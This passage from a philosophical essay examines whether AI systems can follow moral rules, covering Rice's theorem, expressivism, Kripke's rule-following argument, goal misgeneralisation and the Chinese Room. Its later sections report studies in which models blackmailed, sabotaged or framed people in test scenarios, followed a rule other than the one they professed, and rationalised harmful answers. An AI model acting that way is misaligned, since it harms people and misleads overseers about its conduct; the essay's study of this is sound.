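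Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to almost everything one might ask about a program's behaviour. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, states it in terms of partial computable functions. A program's function pairs each input with the resulting output and has no value for inputs on which the program runs forever. A property P is a set of such functions, and it is trivial if it contains all of them or none. The theorem is then:

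An algorithm can decide, for every program M, whether the function that M computes has P if and only if P is trivial.

The proof turns any checker for a non-trivial P into a solution to the halting problem. Suppose that a program that never stops on any input lacks P. (If it has P, the same argument works with "has" and "lacks" exchanged.) Since P is non-trivial, some program G has it. To find out whether a program M stops on input i, we write a program N that first runs M on i, ignores the result, and then runs G on N's own input. If M stops, N computes the same function as G and so has P. If M runs forever, so does N, and N lacks P. We could therefore use the checker on N to decide whether M stops on i, which no algorithm can do in general.

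Stenseke illustrates this with a set he calls ML, for "moral language", which contains the machines that accept at most three strings of symbols. Membership in ML depends only on which strings a machine accepts. It is also a non-trivial property, because some machines have it, such as one that rejects every string, and others don't, such as one that accepts every string. By Rice's theorem, membership in ML is therefore undecidable.

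That is correct, but the set's only connection to morality is its name. Stenseke then argues by analogy that as long as people disagree about what moral terms mean, and different agents compute different outputs, "there can never be a decidable moral language". Rice's theorem doesn't support this step, because it concerns what arbitrary programs compute, and ML contains machines, not words or their meanings.

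Disagreement does not make a problem undecidable. Two nurses may disagree about whether "night" begins at nine or ten, but under either definition, a clock is enough to tell whether it is night. Everyone might agree on the rule "never start a program that will run forever", yet no algorithm could determine in every case whether starting a program would break it. An undecidable problem has a correct answer in each instance, but no algorithm finds all of them. If disagreement about "wrong" is so deep that some moral questions have no correct answer, the word is indeterminate, and someone has to settle its meaning before it makes sense to ask whether an algorithm could apply it.

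Rice's theorem limits what the hospital can check. Even if the staff have somehow settled which replies are deceptive in which situations, no general procedure can correctly determine, for every control program a supplier might send, whether it will always comply with "do not deceive the patient". As Fox emphasises, this does not prevent anyone from establishing that a particular program complies. For example, a robot that answers every question with "please ask a nurse" is easy to check.

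Fox also distinguishes properties of functions from traits of machines. A trait is semantic if any two machines that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. Other traits depend on how a machine works, and Rice's theorem does not cover them. Whether a machine has exactly n states, for instance, is decidable. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that safety concerns what a system does, so the theorem does apply to it. That seems right for compliance with a rule, but understanding may be different. If one robot could grasp why deception is wrong while another, without grasping it, produced the same replies from an enormous table, understanding would not be a semantic trait. Rice's theorem would then not apply, though whether a machine understands might still be undecidable for some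 other reason.

Engineers can avoid the theorem by restricting which programs they allow. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building AI systems that always stop. A neural network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed amount of computation for each input. If the input is L bits long, a checker can run the network on all 2ᴸ possible inputs and compare each output with the rule. This makes compliance decidable, but the check is infeasible in practice because even a 100-character message, at eight bits per character, allows more than 10²⁴⁰ possible inputs.

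Melo and colleagues prefer to check each output as the system produces it. A "judge function" receives the input and the proposed output and returns true or false. If it returns false, the system replaces the output with a harmless one that the judge accepts. This works for any model that always stops. A language model stops if engineers cap the length of its answers, but an agent that calls the model repeatedly may not stop unless they also cap its steps. The researchers assume the judge function already exists, and they call defining it the main practical difficulty. For the ward robot, the judge function would have to tell deceptive replies from honest ones.

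Melo and colleagues go too far when they say that guaranteed halting makes a system's other properties decidable. The exhaustive check also depends on inputs of limited length. Primitive recursive functions, for example, can be computed by programs that use only loops whose number of repetitions is set before they start, so these programs always stop. *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (2016) notes that Rice's theorem is false for this class. For instance, one can find out whether such a program outputs 0 on input 5 by running it. But when inputs can be any length, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program in the class always gives the same answer. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (2015) works out exactly which properties are decidable for this and similar classes.

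Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking a finite system does not guarantee what it will become if it can modify itself. He cites Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no algorithm can list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. But the theorem covers finite structures with no upper limit on their size. A ward robot with fixed memory has a finite number of possible states, however it rewrites its software, so the obstacle to checking it is the number of states to search. The objection is stronger against a system that can keep adding hardware.

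Stenseke draws further sceptical arguments from the Liar paradox, the sentence "this sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. Alfred Tarski traced the problem to languages that can describe the truth of their own sentences, and he proposed discussing the truth of a language's sentences only in a higher language. Saul Kripke showed that ordinary remarks can be paradoxical too. Suppose a nurse says "most of what the robot says about scans is false", and the robot says "everything the nurse says about scans is true". If the robot's other remarks about scans are half true and half false, and the nurse's are all true, these two remarks produce a paradox. Kripke left such sentences without a truth value, but the paradox returns with the sentence "this sentence is either false or undefined". Stenseke also cites an argument by Dahl (2022) that no theory can explain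 meaning for every language, including its own.

These are serious problems for a general theory of truth, but they aren't specifically about moral words or machines. English can describe the truth of its own sentences, yet nurses who speak it understand the word "wrong". The rule "It is wrong to deceive the patient" does not refer to its own truth, and engineers could write the robot's rules in a language with no word for "true".

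### Expressing attitudes and plans

Stenseke's more pragmatic suggestion is to deny that moral sentences are true or false and look at how people use them. A. J. Ayer wrote in 1936 that adding "you acted wrongly" to "you stole that money" adds no fact about the theft, and is like mentioning the theft in a tone of horror. This view would explain why Moore's questions stay open, since one can describe an act completely without being for or against it. It would also explain why people on the two planets still disagree after comparing their causal histories, since one favours the lie and the other opposes it.

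If moral sentences work like cries of disapproval, however, it is hard to see how they can take part in arguments. Peter Geach pressed this problem in the 1960s, drawing on Gottlob Frege. Here is a version for the ward:

1. It is wrong to deceive the patient.
2. If it is wrong to deceive the patient, it is wrong to get a nurse to deceive her.
3. Therefore, it is wrong to get a nurse to deceive her.

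The inference is valid. Someone who asserts the first premise expresses disapproval of deceiving the patient. Someone who asserts the second need not disapprove of anything, because "it is wrong to deceive the patient" appears there only as a condition. If the meaning of "wrong" is the disapproval it expresses, the word seems to have different meanings in the two premises. The argument would then be invalid, like one that uses "bank" to mean a riverside in one premise and a financial institution in the other. Jørgensen's puzzle about commands is similar, but Geach's applies to sentences that look like ordinary statements.

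Allan Gibbard's reply, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), replaces possible worlds with pairs (w, n). Here w is a world and n is a complete system of norms that forbids or allows each act. "Deceiving the patient is wrong" holds at a pair if n forbids deceiving her in w. If the facts stay fixed, the argument involves four kinds of norm system:

| Norm system | Deceiving the patient | Getting a nurse to deceive her | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Conclusion |
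|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | forbidden | forbidden | holds | holds | holds |
| n2 | forbidden | allowed | holds | fails | fails |
| n3 | allowed | forbidden | fails | holds | holds |
| n4 | allowed | allowed | fails | holds | fails |

The two premises hold together only at n1, and the conclusion holds there too. Accepting a premise means ruling out the norm systems at which it fails. Someone who accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion has ruled out every system, and so has no complete set of norms left to hold. The word "wrong" means the same in both premises, although only the first expresses a rejection of deceiving the patient.

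Negation is a harder test for expressivists. Nicholas Unwin pointed out in 1999 that failing to think lying is wrong differs from thinking that it is not wrong. A person who has never considered lying doesn't think it is wrong, but doesn't think it is not wrong either. An expressivist therefore needs an attitude of tolerating lying, and an explanation of why tolerating lying conflicts with disapproving of it. No system in Gibbard's table both forbids and allows the same act, but Gibbard stipulated this. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), where he treated moral judgements as planning, he took disagreeing with a plan as basic. His critics reply that this assumes the conflict he needed to explain.

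A program can fill in the table as easily as it can evaluate O¬d in the three-world model, but doing so doesn't amount to disapproving of anything. For an expressivist, the robot would also have to be in the state of mind that its sentence expresses, and what this requires depends on the version of expressivism. Lu argues that theories based on emotions or desires are a poor fit for machines, because a machine could reason about morality without having either. Lu also finds that classifying a machine's moral sentences as commands or wishes doesn't help, because accounts of what makes a sentence a command also refer to mental states.

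Gibbard's later view is less demanding in this respect. Lu allows that a machine without any feelings could have moral intentions, in the sense of structured plans that guide its actions. If so, it could have the kind of plans that Gibbard thinks moral judgements express. These plans would have to cover situations well beyond the robot's own job, since Gibbard's planners decide what to do even in circumstances they will never face, such as Caesar's at the Rubicon. To judge that a surgeon wronged a patient, the ward robot would need a plan for the surgeon's situation that is connected with the plans it acts on, not just a list of acts for which it prints "wrong".

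People who only want moral advice may not need to settle any of this. Lu reports that Klincewicz and Frank propose a least demanding view on which a user could accept an AI system's statements as moral judgements. The view holds that moral sentences can be true or false, that there are no moral properties, and that a moral judgement need not motivate whoever makes it. On this view, the machine needs neither feelings nor a way to detect moral facts. Lu replies that a view can be convenient for users and still be wrong about what the machine is doing.

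Lu holds that current language models do not reason morally, because they generate moral sentences by predicting the next token and cannot derive the principles they should follow. The first reason fits poorly with Lu's criteria, which concern what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. Whether a model can derive and revise principles is an empirical question.

### Conventions and reasons

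David Lewis explained in *Convention* (1969) how signals can get meanings without anyone assigning them. Suppose the robot can see whether a patient is asleep and can turn on a red or a green light, and a nurse outside has to decide whether to go in. Both do well if the nurse goes in only when the patient is awake. They could use red for "asleep" and green for "awake", or the reverse, and once either practice is established, neither gains by being the only one to depart from it. Researchers including Brian Skyrms have shown that very simple learners can arrive at such a system by trial and error, so a signal can have this kind of meaning even if no one involved has feelings or a theory of meaning.

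In a signal this simple, red serves as both a report ("she is asleep") and an instruction ("wait"), so one can't say which of the two it means. A robot that marked some replies "wrong" and had the staff withhold them would be using the word in much the same way, both to describe the replies and to discourage their use. We could explain this practice without choosing between cognitivism and expressivism.

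Lewis required more for a language. As Stenseke recounts, he later held that a population uses a language if it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in that language, "sustained by an interest in communication". Each member expects the others to conform and so has a reason to conform too. To take part in such a convention, a machine would need expectations about its listeners and some interest in being understood by them. On a generous reading, a system has both if it predicts how people will respond and its goals depend on their response.

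Conventions in Lewis's sense are also arbitrary, since another regularity would have served. The sound of the word "wrong" is arbitrary in this way, but it is much less plausible that the wrongness of deceiving patients is. In Donald Oken's 1961 survey, about 90 per cent of doctors at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. By 1979, a similar survey found 97 per cent in favour of telling them. If the prevailing practice determined what was wrong, any doctor who called the silence wrong in 1961 was mistaken or was misusing the word. It seems more likely that the doctor used the word correctly to criticise the practice. Stenseke makes the related point that a bad convention can last because nobody gains by abandoning it alone, and that although an algorithm can find some equilibria of this general kind efficiently, finding the best one is intractable in the worst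 case.

Robert Brandom's account, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), leaves more room for critics. He locates meaning in "the game of giving and asking for reasons". Anyone who asserts something commits to what follows from it and to defending it if challenged. Other speakers keep score of what each person is committed to and entitled to say. A parrot trained to say "red" when it sees something red responds reliably, but it doesn't understand the word, because it can't tell that being red implies being coloured or rules out being green.

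Suppose the robot says "it would be wrong to tell her that the scan was clear". It must then also hold that a nurse shouldn't tell her so, unless something distinguishes the two cases. If asked why it would be wrong, it can answer that she would be making decisions about her treatment based on a falsehood. If a nurse then mentions the patient in the placebo trial, the robot must explain why that deception is different or withdraw the general claim that deceiving patients is always wrong. A doctor in 1961 could have challenged her colleagues in the same way, whatever most of them were doing.

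A program can keep this kind of score, and language models readily produce reasons and objections. Stenseke thought that Brandom's game might require more autonomy and freedom than computational models had in 2023. A more modest requirement is that the robot's commitments persist. If it tells one nurse that a lie would be wrong and another that it would be fine, and nothing in the second conversation counts as a reason for the change, it is hard to say what it was committed to. The same is true if it drops its view whenever someone objects. Lu cites evidence that language models giving advice tend to tell users they are in the right, which is the opposite of holding them to their commitments.

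Unlike a program that counts past statements, Brandom's scorekeepers also treat the robot as committed to verdicts on replies that nobody has yet considered, and they may say that it got one of those verdicts wrong by its own standards. The robot can be wrong by its own standards only if it has been following one particular rule about deception all along, even though its past answers fit many others.

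## What makes it one rule rather than another that a machine follows

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work an argument that nothing about a person settles which rule she has been following. His main example is addition. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and define an operation called "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

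x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has done so far is correct whether she was adding or computing quus. Now she works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic tells her that by "plus" she has always meant quus, so to go on as before she should answer 5.

Kripke called this suggestion "absolutely wild", but he asked which fact about her refutes it. Her past answers don't refute it. She might say that she learned a general method for adding two numbers, which is to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the lot. But she has only ever counted small heaps, and the sceptic can say that by "count" she also meant something that departs from ordinary counting at 57. Any further instruction she cites will consist of more words, which she could also have meant in an unexpected way.

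The sceptic lets her know everything about her own mind and behaviour, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, so the puzzle doesn't depend on poor memory. If she still can't find a fact that makes addition what she meant, the sceptic concludes that there isn't one, and the same reasoning applies to what she means now. Kripke considered and rejected several other candidates, including a special feeling that goes with adding and the greater simplicity of addition. Simplicity might help her choose between two guesses about what she meant, but the sceptic denies that there is any fact for the guesses to be about.

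A similar rule for the ward uses a made-up verb, "queceive". Queceiving a patient means deceiving her if she is under 90, and otherwise telling her something true that she did not know. The ward robot has never had a patient of 90 or over, so every reply it has vetoed or allowed fits both "do not deceive the patient" and "do not queceive the patient". Tomorrow a woman of 91 will ask about her scan, and the second rule will forbid the robot to tell her the result, which the first rule allows. Putnam's permutations changed what the robot's symbols referred to without changing any verdict, but these two rules give different verdicts in her case.

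Although nobody expects a robot to learn a rule about queceiving, it could quite easily learn "do not say anything the patient could find out to be false" if every lie that staff have corrected was one the patient could have found out about.

### Reading the rule off the program

The obvious reply is that a robot, unlike a person, has a program that an engineer can read. If age appears nowhere in the program, the robot isn't following the rule about queceiving.

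Kripke answered that a program is also a text, so the sceptic can claim that "if" in that programming language has an odd meaning for patients over 90. An engineer will say that it doesn't matter what anyone takes "if" to mean, because the hardware executes it in one way. But this reply relies on the physical machine, and Kripke raised the further difficulties that the machine is finite and can break down.

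Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, sets out Kripke's argument from the transcript of a lecture Kripke gave in 1984. Let N be a power of ten greater than the number of particles in the visible universe. "Nultiplication" gives the product of two numbers if both are below N, and zero otherwise. No calculator will ever receive a number as large as N, so nothing it does shows that it multiplies rather than nultiplies. It doesn't help to say that the calculator would give the product if it had unlimited memory and never malfunctioned, because a machine malfunctions when it fails to do what it should, and that depends on which program it is running. Burgess regards this as the most important point in Kripke's discussion. "This machine is malfunctioning" does not describe a physical property, although "this machine is malfunctioning as an implementation of program T" arguably does.

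Suppose a worn chip lets the ward robot lie whenever the room is warmer than 30 degrees. The robot is faulty if its rule is "do not deceive the patient", but works correctly if its rule is "do not deceive the patient in rooms of 30 degrees or less". A physicist would describe the chip the same way in both cases.

We can still learn things by looking inside the robot that we couldn't learn from its past behaviour. If no information about age reaches the part that vetoes replies, the robot can't treat a woman of 91 differently because of her age. Rules that differ only for numbers above N won't harm anyone on a ward. Identifying mistakes is a more serious problem. A robot that always vetoes false statements but lets through misleading truths, such as "the doctor hasn't mentioned anything to worry about", could be following "do not deceive" badly or "do not state falsehoods" well. From a complete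 account of its circuits we could predict every reply, but we still wouldn't know which replies were mistakes. Kripke raised the same objection to explaining meaning by a person's dispositions, which concern what she will say and not what she ought to say.

### Designers, training and other people

People rarely notice this difficulty with machines because somebody usually designed the machine for a purpose. The hospital bought the robot to prevent deception, so the robot is faulty if it lets through a reply that is true but misleading. This is a reasonable answer for a robot, and a better one than we can give for a brain, which had no designer whose intentions we know. But the standard then comes from the hospital rather than the robot. A robot that waits for staff to type in which replies are deceptive has the same purpose, although nothing in it is about deception. The sceptic can also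 ask what makes it true that the designers meant deception rather than queception.

Ruth Millikan argued in 1990 that a creature's history can supply a standard without a designer. A male hoverfly intercepts a female by turning through an angle that depends on how fast her image crosses his eye. Endless other rules fit the turns hoverflies have made so far, but conforming to this one explains why their ancestors caught mates. A fly that turns the wrong way therefore breaks a rule, even though no one stated it. Kripke would not have accepted this. On Burgess's account, once we give up the idea of a creator, we can say that the heart pumps blood but not that pumping blood is its purpose.

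Millikan's idea may suit trained machines better than animals, since engineers train them for a purpose. Training strengthens whatever produced the approved replies, so one could say that the job of the robot's detector is to respond to the feature that earned the approval. Jerry Fodor objected to such theories using the example of a frog, which snaps at flies but also at any other small dark thing that moves. If such things were nearly always flies in its ancestors' ponds, the frog's history doesn't show whether it is meant to catch flies or small dark moving things. Similarly, if the patient could have found out about every deceptive reply in the robot's training, that training doesn't show whether the detector is meant to respond to deception or to the possibility of being found out.

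Kripke's own solution was to look at how a person's answers compare with other people's, rather than for a fact about the individual. We say that someone means addition by "plus" if her answers agree with theirs often enough, and we correct her when they don't. In *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, Seo and Thorson apply a similar idea to machines. A diner who works out a tip is following a rule, because she can get it wrong and others can tell her so. A falling rock's behaviour is governed by rules, but the rock isn't following them, because it can't make a mistake.

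Seo and Thorson assume that human and machine reasoning are both computation, and they argue that programmers can in principle rewrite any rule as a procedure. It can still be hard to know whether they have succeeded with a particular rule. Before a machine can apply "pay for items before leaving the shop", it has to recognise that it is in a shop, which takes further rules, and so on "all the way down". Correction by other people can stop this regress when those people agree about what counts as a mistake. Seo and Thorson point out that for ethical rules there may be no agreed community to ask. A patient's nurses might think that keeping quiet about her poor prognosis deceives her, while her family thinks it is kind and honest. Even a community that agrees can be wrong, as most of the Chicago doctors probably were in 1961.

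### Three problems for written rules

Badea and Artus (2021) apply Wittgenstein's argument to machine ethics in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*. Their Interpretation Problem is that a machine can read any rule or goal in indefinitely many ways, including valid ones that we would not approve of. Adding more rules doesn't remove the problem because the machine has to interpret those too. Under their proposed "Law of Interpretative Exposure", the risk grows with the machine's causal connection to the world. An unexpected reading by a program that plans medical treatment can therefore do much more damage than one by a chess program.

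One of their examples is the "flying wedge" in American football, in which players once linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field. No rule forbade it, but it was dangerous and dull to watch, so the game's authorities banned it. Badea and Artus conclude that values such as skill and flair, which appear nowhere in the rules, guide how people interpret and revise those rules.

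The wedge illustrates a gap in the rules rather than the problem Kripke described, because everyone agreed that it was legal. Seo and Thorson take a similar example from the playwright Jean Kerr, who gave her sons a list of rules before a dinner party and then found that they had eaten the daisies on the table, which no rule forbade. The ward robot could find a harmful act that no rule covers, or it could take "deceive" to mean something other than what the hospital meant. The hospital can fix some gaps by adding a rule, but the new rule won't help if the robot misunderstands its words.

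Badea and Artus want machines to interpret rules in the light of such values, and they recommend teaching values by "Show, not Tell" to give the machine a virtuous character. This follows Aristotle, who thought that people acquire practical wisdom through long experience. One might object that a thousand honest replies won't distinguish honesty from its rivals, just as a thousand sums don't distinguish plus from quus in Kripke's argument. The best defence of showing comes from Wittgenstein, who thought that a person can grasp a rule without interpreting it and show this grasp in what she does. Examples can change how a learner responds without giving her another sentence to interpret, though they can't guarantee that she will respond to the right feature.

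Arvan, in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, presents the choice as a trilemma:

- Engineers can fix the meaning of each moral term strictly. The machine will then behave mechanically and at odds with how people understand morality.
- They can leave the machine free to interpret the terms. People disagree about the right interpretation, and the machine may find loopholes that "justify" terrible acts.
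- They can let it learn interpretations from human behaviour. It will then copy human failings, and it may magnify them if it is more capable than we are.

Arvan illustrates the strict option with the film *I, Robot*. In it, a robot rescues a man from a car crash and leaves a child because her chance of survival is slightly lower, and the man is horrified.

Arvan thinks that people escape the trilemma by imagining different pasts and futures and negotiating with one another over what a principle should mean in a new case. He expects that machines with the same ability would use it more reliably than we do. The trilemma's claim about learning is its least convincing part. People lie, but they also blame liars, and a system can learn from both. Language models learn from text full of such criticism, and developers also give them feedback about which replies are acceptable.

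### Whether morality can be codified

John McDowell argued in 1979 that no set of rules could capture what a good person knows. However carefully someone writes the rules, applying them mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. He suggested that people resist this conclusion because they assume anyone who acts consistently must have an inner formula, an assumption he used Wittgenstein to attack. Even someone who continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 has no inner formula that guarantees her next step. She goes on as others do because she shares their sense of what counts as doing the same thing again. If people can do arithmetic without such a guarantee, a kind person can also act consistently without one.

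In 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that moral judgement can't be reduced to rules and a machine can only follow rules, so no machine can exercise moral judgement. They separately objected that even a machine that reached the right verdicts would not be acting for the right reasons.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith had already challenged the claim that morality can't be codified in 2000. Everyone learns the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then applies it to new cases. They argued that this would be impossible unless right acts had some pattern in common, and that someone could in principle state any such pattern. McDowell's supporters can reply that only people who already share the relevant concerns can see the pattern, so no list of neutral facts would reveal it.

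Machine learning weakens the argument about weapons even if McDowell is right. Engineers don't have to write down what a trained network learns, but its weights are still an exact procedure for getting from input to output. If a network agreed with a wise nurse about every case on the ward, its weights would in a sense codify her judgement, but as billions of numbers that nobody could consult or teach from. This wouldn't refute McDowell's claim, which is about principles that people can state and apply, but it wouldn't follow from his claim that a machine can't match a good person's verdicts.

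### When two rules fit the same training

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program gradually changes its behaviour to earn more reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still jumped over obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" had earned the same rewards in training, and the agent had learned something closer to the second. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases like this, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

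A quus-like rule is a philosopher's invention, but "go to the end" is a natural rule, and probably an easier one to learn. The experimenters could move the coin to find out which rule the agent had learned. This test is enough for an engineer who wants to know which of two likely rules will govern the next case, though it doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic, who can always invent another rule that fits the new results too.

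Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, created a similar ambiguity for language models. Their models assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. A crew can win a job because it is the cheapest or because a charter favours it. The charter has no rule about cost and generally favours the qualified crew with the fewest jobs that year. The researchers first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then gave all the models 8,192 worked examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

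When the two motives later pointed to different crews, the models trained on charter documents followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, and those trained on profit documents chose the profitable crew 92 per cent of the time. The documents had therefore determined which rule the models followed when the examples were consistent with both. But when the researchers replaced just 164 of the examples, 2 per cent, with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the rate of following the charter fell from 90 to 13 per cent. The altered models still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so a hospital that asked one which rule it followed would get a misleading answer.

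Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model extends a written rule to cases that no example covers. This time, the worked examples covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. Charter documents raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 per cent in their largest model and from 26 to 37 per cent in a smaller one. The gains shrank when the documents described those two clauses but didn't show anyone applying them. The researchers usually trained only one model for each condition, and choosing a crew is much simpler than deciding whether a reply deceives someone. Still, these results are some evidence for Badea and Artus's preference for showing.

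### Training on the reasons for a rule

A nurse who knows why deception is wrong can apply the rule against it to cases she has never seen. If a model could learn the reason too, it might do the same. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reported results that support this idea in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach a goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, and it did so in 22 per cent of cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted similar temptations reduced this only to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

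A much smaller set of examples, in which the assistant advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked just as well. These situations were quite unlike the tests, which makes it harder to explain the improvement as copying. But the rate rose to 19 per cent when the researchers left out the step in which a model rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the improvement to the reasoning, although rewriting could have improved the advice in other ways. The developer was also testing its own model, and the researchers say they cannot fully explain why the methods work.

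Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, more directly compared the effects of giving a model different reasons for the same rules, and found little difference. They trained a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, on three versions of five rules, among them "be honest" and "avoid harm". In one version, the rules came without reasons. In another, they were presented as binding because the model's constitution assigned them. In the third, the other rules were derived from a commitment to American interests. The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the rules. All three models gave harmful answers at similar rates and argued about as often that the rule against harm didn't apply. One model wrote in its reasoning that a shiv was "just a small weapon", the kind of interpretation that worries Badea and Artus.

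That result counts against the idea that any reason is better than none. It is weaker evidence about moral reasons, because the reason for avoiding harm in the third version was that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. A nurse would hardly recognise that as the reason why harming a patient is wrong. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model on each version.

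Other results are inconclusive. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports that training a model on fictional scenarios about well-behaved AI systems did not meaningfully improve its conduct in realistic conversations and tasks, but the scenarios did not set out rules with reasons. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, found that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved behaviour well outside the areas used for training. If rewards alone can produce good behaviour in new cases, such behaviour doesn't show that a model has learned the reason for a rule.

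A better test would use cases in which the reason for a rule and its wording call for different actions. The patient in the drug trial agreed not to know whether her pills were real, so a model that had learned why deception is wrong should let the robot hand over the placebo but still stop it from lying to her about her scan. Kutasov and colleagues counted how often a model misbehaved, and Khursheed and colleagues mostly did the same. A model could do well on these counts by refusing whenever a reply might leave someone with a false belief.

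## The symbol grounding problem and the answers to it

When a patient speaks, the ward robot's microphone and software turn her words into a string of symbols, and its program turns that string into another one. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) gives the best-known argument that no program understands anything merely by doing this. In it, the philosopher John Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He uses the rulebook to look up which characters to hand out when certain shapes come in. The people outside see the papers they send in as questions and the ones he returns as answers. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.

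His immediate target was a set of programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Told that a customer stormed out over a burnt hamburger without paying, such a program could answer that he hadn't eaten it, which the story never states. Searle used the name "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program literally understands such stories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out his case against it roughly as follows:

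1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore, strong AI is false.

Searle believed that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine that does. In his view, understanding depends on the causal powers of the brain's biology, though he left open whether other materials might have equivalent powers. He argued that a program can't supply these powers by itself, because the same program can run on almost anything, including a man with a rulebook or a set of water pipes.

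### Looking for the one who understands

Defenders of the systems reply grant that the man in the room understands no Chinese, but they attribute understanding to the whole system, which also includes the rulebook, the stored characters and the scratch paper. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not know which character meant "hamburger". He also thought the reply would attribute understanding to too many things. His stomach, for example, processes information at some level of description, but nobody thinks it understands anything.

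The answer about memorising assumes that if the system is inside Searle, he must understand whatever it understands. David Cole disputed this. He pointed out that if someone outside asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the replies won't describe Searle or draw on his memories. If anyone understands those questions, it is a distinct mind created by the running program, and Searle's failure to understand them is not evidence either way about whether that mind exists. Cole's objection reveals a gap in Searle's argument, but it gives no reason to believe that the second mind exists.

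The robot reply is that a computer in a body with a camera and limbs could learn what a hamburger is by seeing and handling one. Searle noted that this concedes his main point, since it adds causal relations with the world to the manipulation of symbols. He also thought the addition didn't help. If he sat inside the robot, some of the Chinese characters he received could come from its camera and some of those he sent out could move its legs, but he would still just follow the rulebook and wouldn't know about the camera or the legs. If the robot worked on a hospital ward, he might discard a deceptive reply without knowing that there was a patient.

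But the robot reply doesn't require the man to know any of this. Someone who accepts the causal answer to Putnam can say that the character for "patient" is about patients because of how the whole robot is connected to them. Searle again looks for understanding in the part that shuffles the symbols, but his opponents never claimed that this part understands.

### The waterfall and the chess program

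Searle later made the stronger claim that what a physical process computes depends entirely on how an observer chooses to describe it, and Putnam gave a similar argument. Scott Aaronson (2011) reconstructs the reasoning with a waterfall in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*.

Suppose the laws of physics turn three starting states of the waterfall, s1, s2 and s3, into t1, t2 and t3, and we want to compute a function that takes 1 to 3, 2 to 1 and 3 to 2. We label the starting states 1, 2 and 3, and we label t1 "3", t2 "1" and t3 "2". Under these labels, the waterfall computes the function. The same method works for any number of states and any way of pairing them up, including one that pairs chess positions with good replies. If a waterfall plays chess as much as a chess computer does, the computer's program can't be what makes its states about chess.

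Aaronson replies that using the waterfall to play chess would require an efficient procedure for turning a chess position into a starting state of the waterfall, and another for reading a good move off the final state. He thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any such procedure would work out the move by itself. He conjectures that for every chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that needs similar time and memory. No one has proved this, but the general principle is familiar in computer science. If positive whole numbers always came written as products of primes, finding their prime factors would be trivial, but only because whoever wrote them down had already done the factoring. Aaronson therefore proposes that calling two computations equivalent is meaningful only if a machine too weak to solve either problem can translate between them.

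That seems to answer the waterfall objection, and it gives the ward robot's program a structure that doesn't depend on the observer. But it doesn't settle what the program is about. A three-line table is enough to swap the patient and the lamp throughout the robot's theory, and reading "Deceives" as "is twice" is about as easy. These rival interpretations preserve the structure of the computation, so limiting the translator's power can't exclude them.

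### Harnad's dictionary

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, turned Searle's objection into a research problem. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he asked how the interpretation of a formal system could be "intrinsic to the system, rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared such a system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. She looks up the characters for "zebra" and finds those for "horse" and "stripes", whose entries contain only more characters.

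Learning Chinese as a second language from the dictionary would be very hard, though people who decipher ancient scripts do something like it, relying on a first language and on knowing what people generally write about. Harnad thought learning Chinese as a first language from the dictionary would be impossible, and added in a footnote that having all of Chinese literature wouldn't help.

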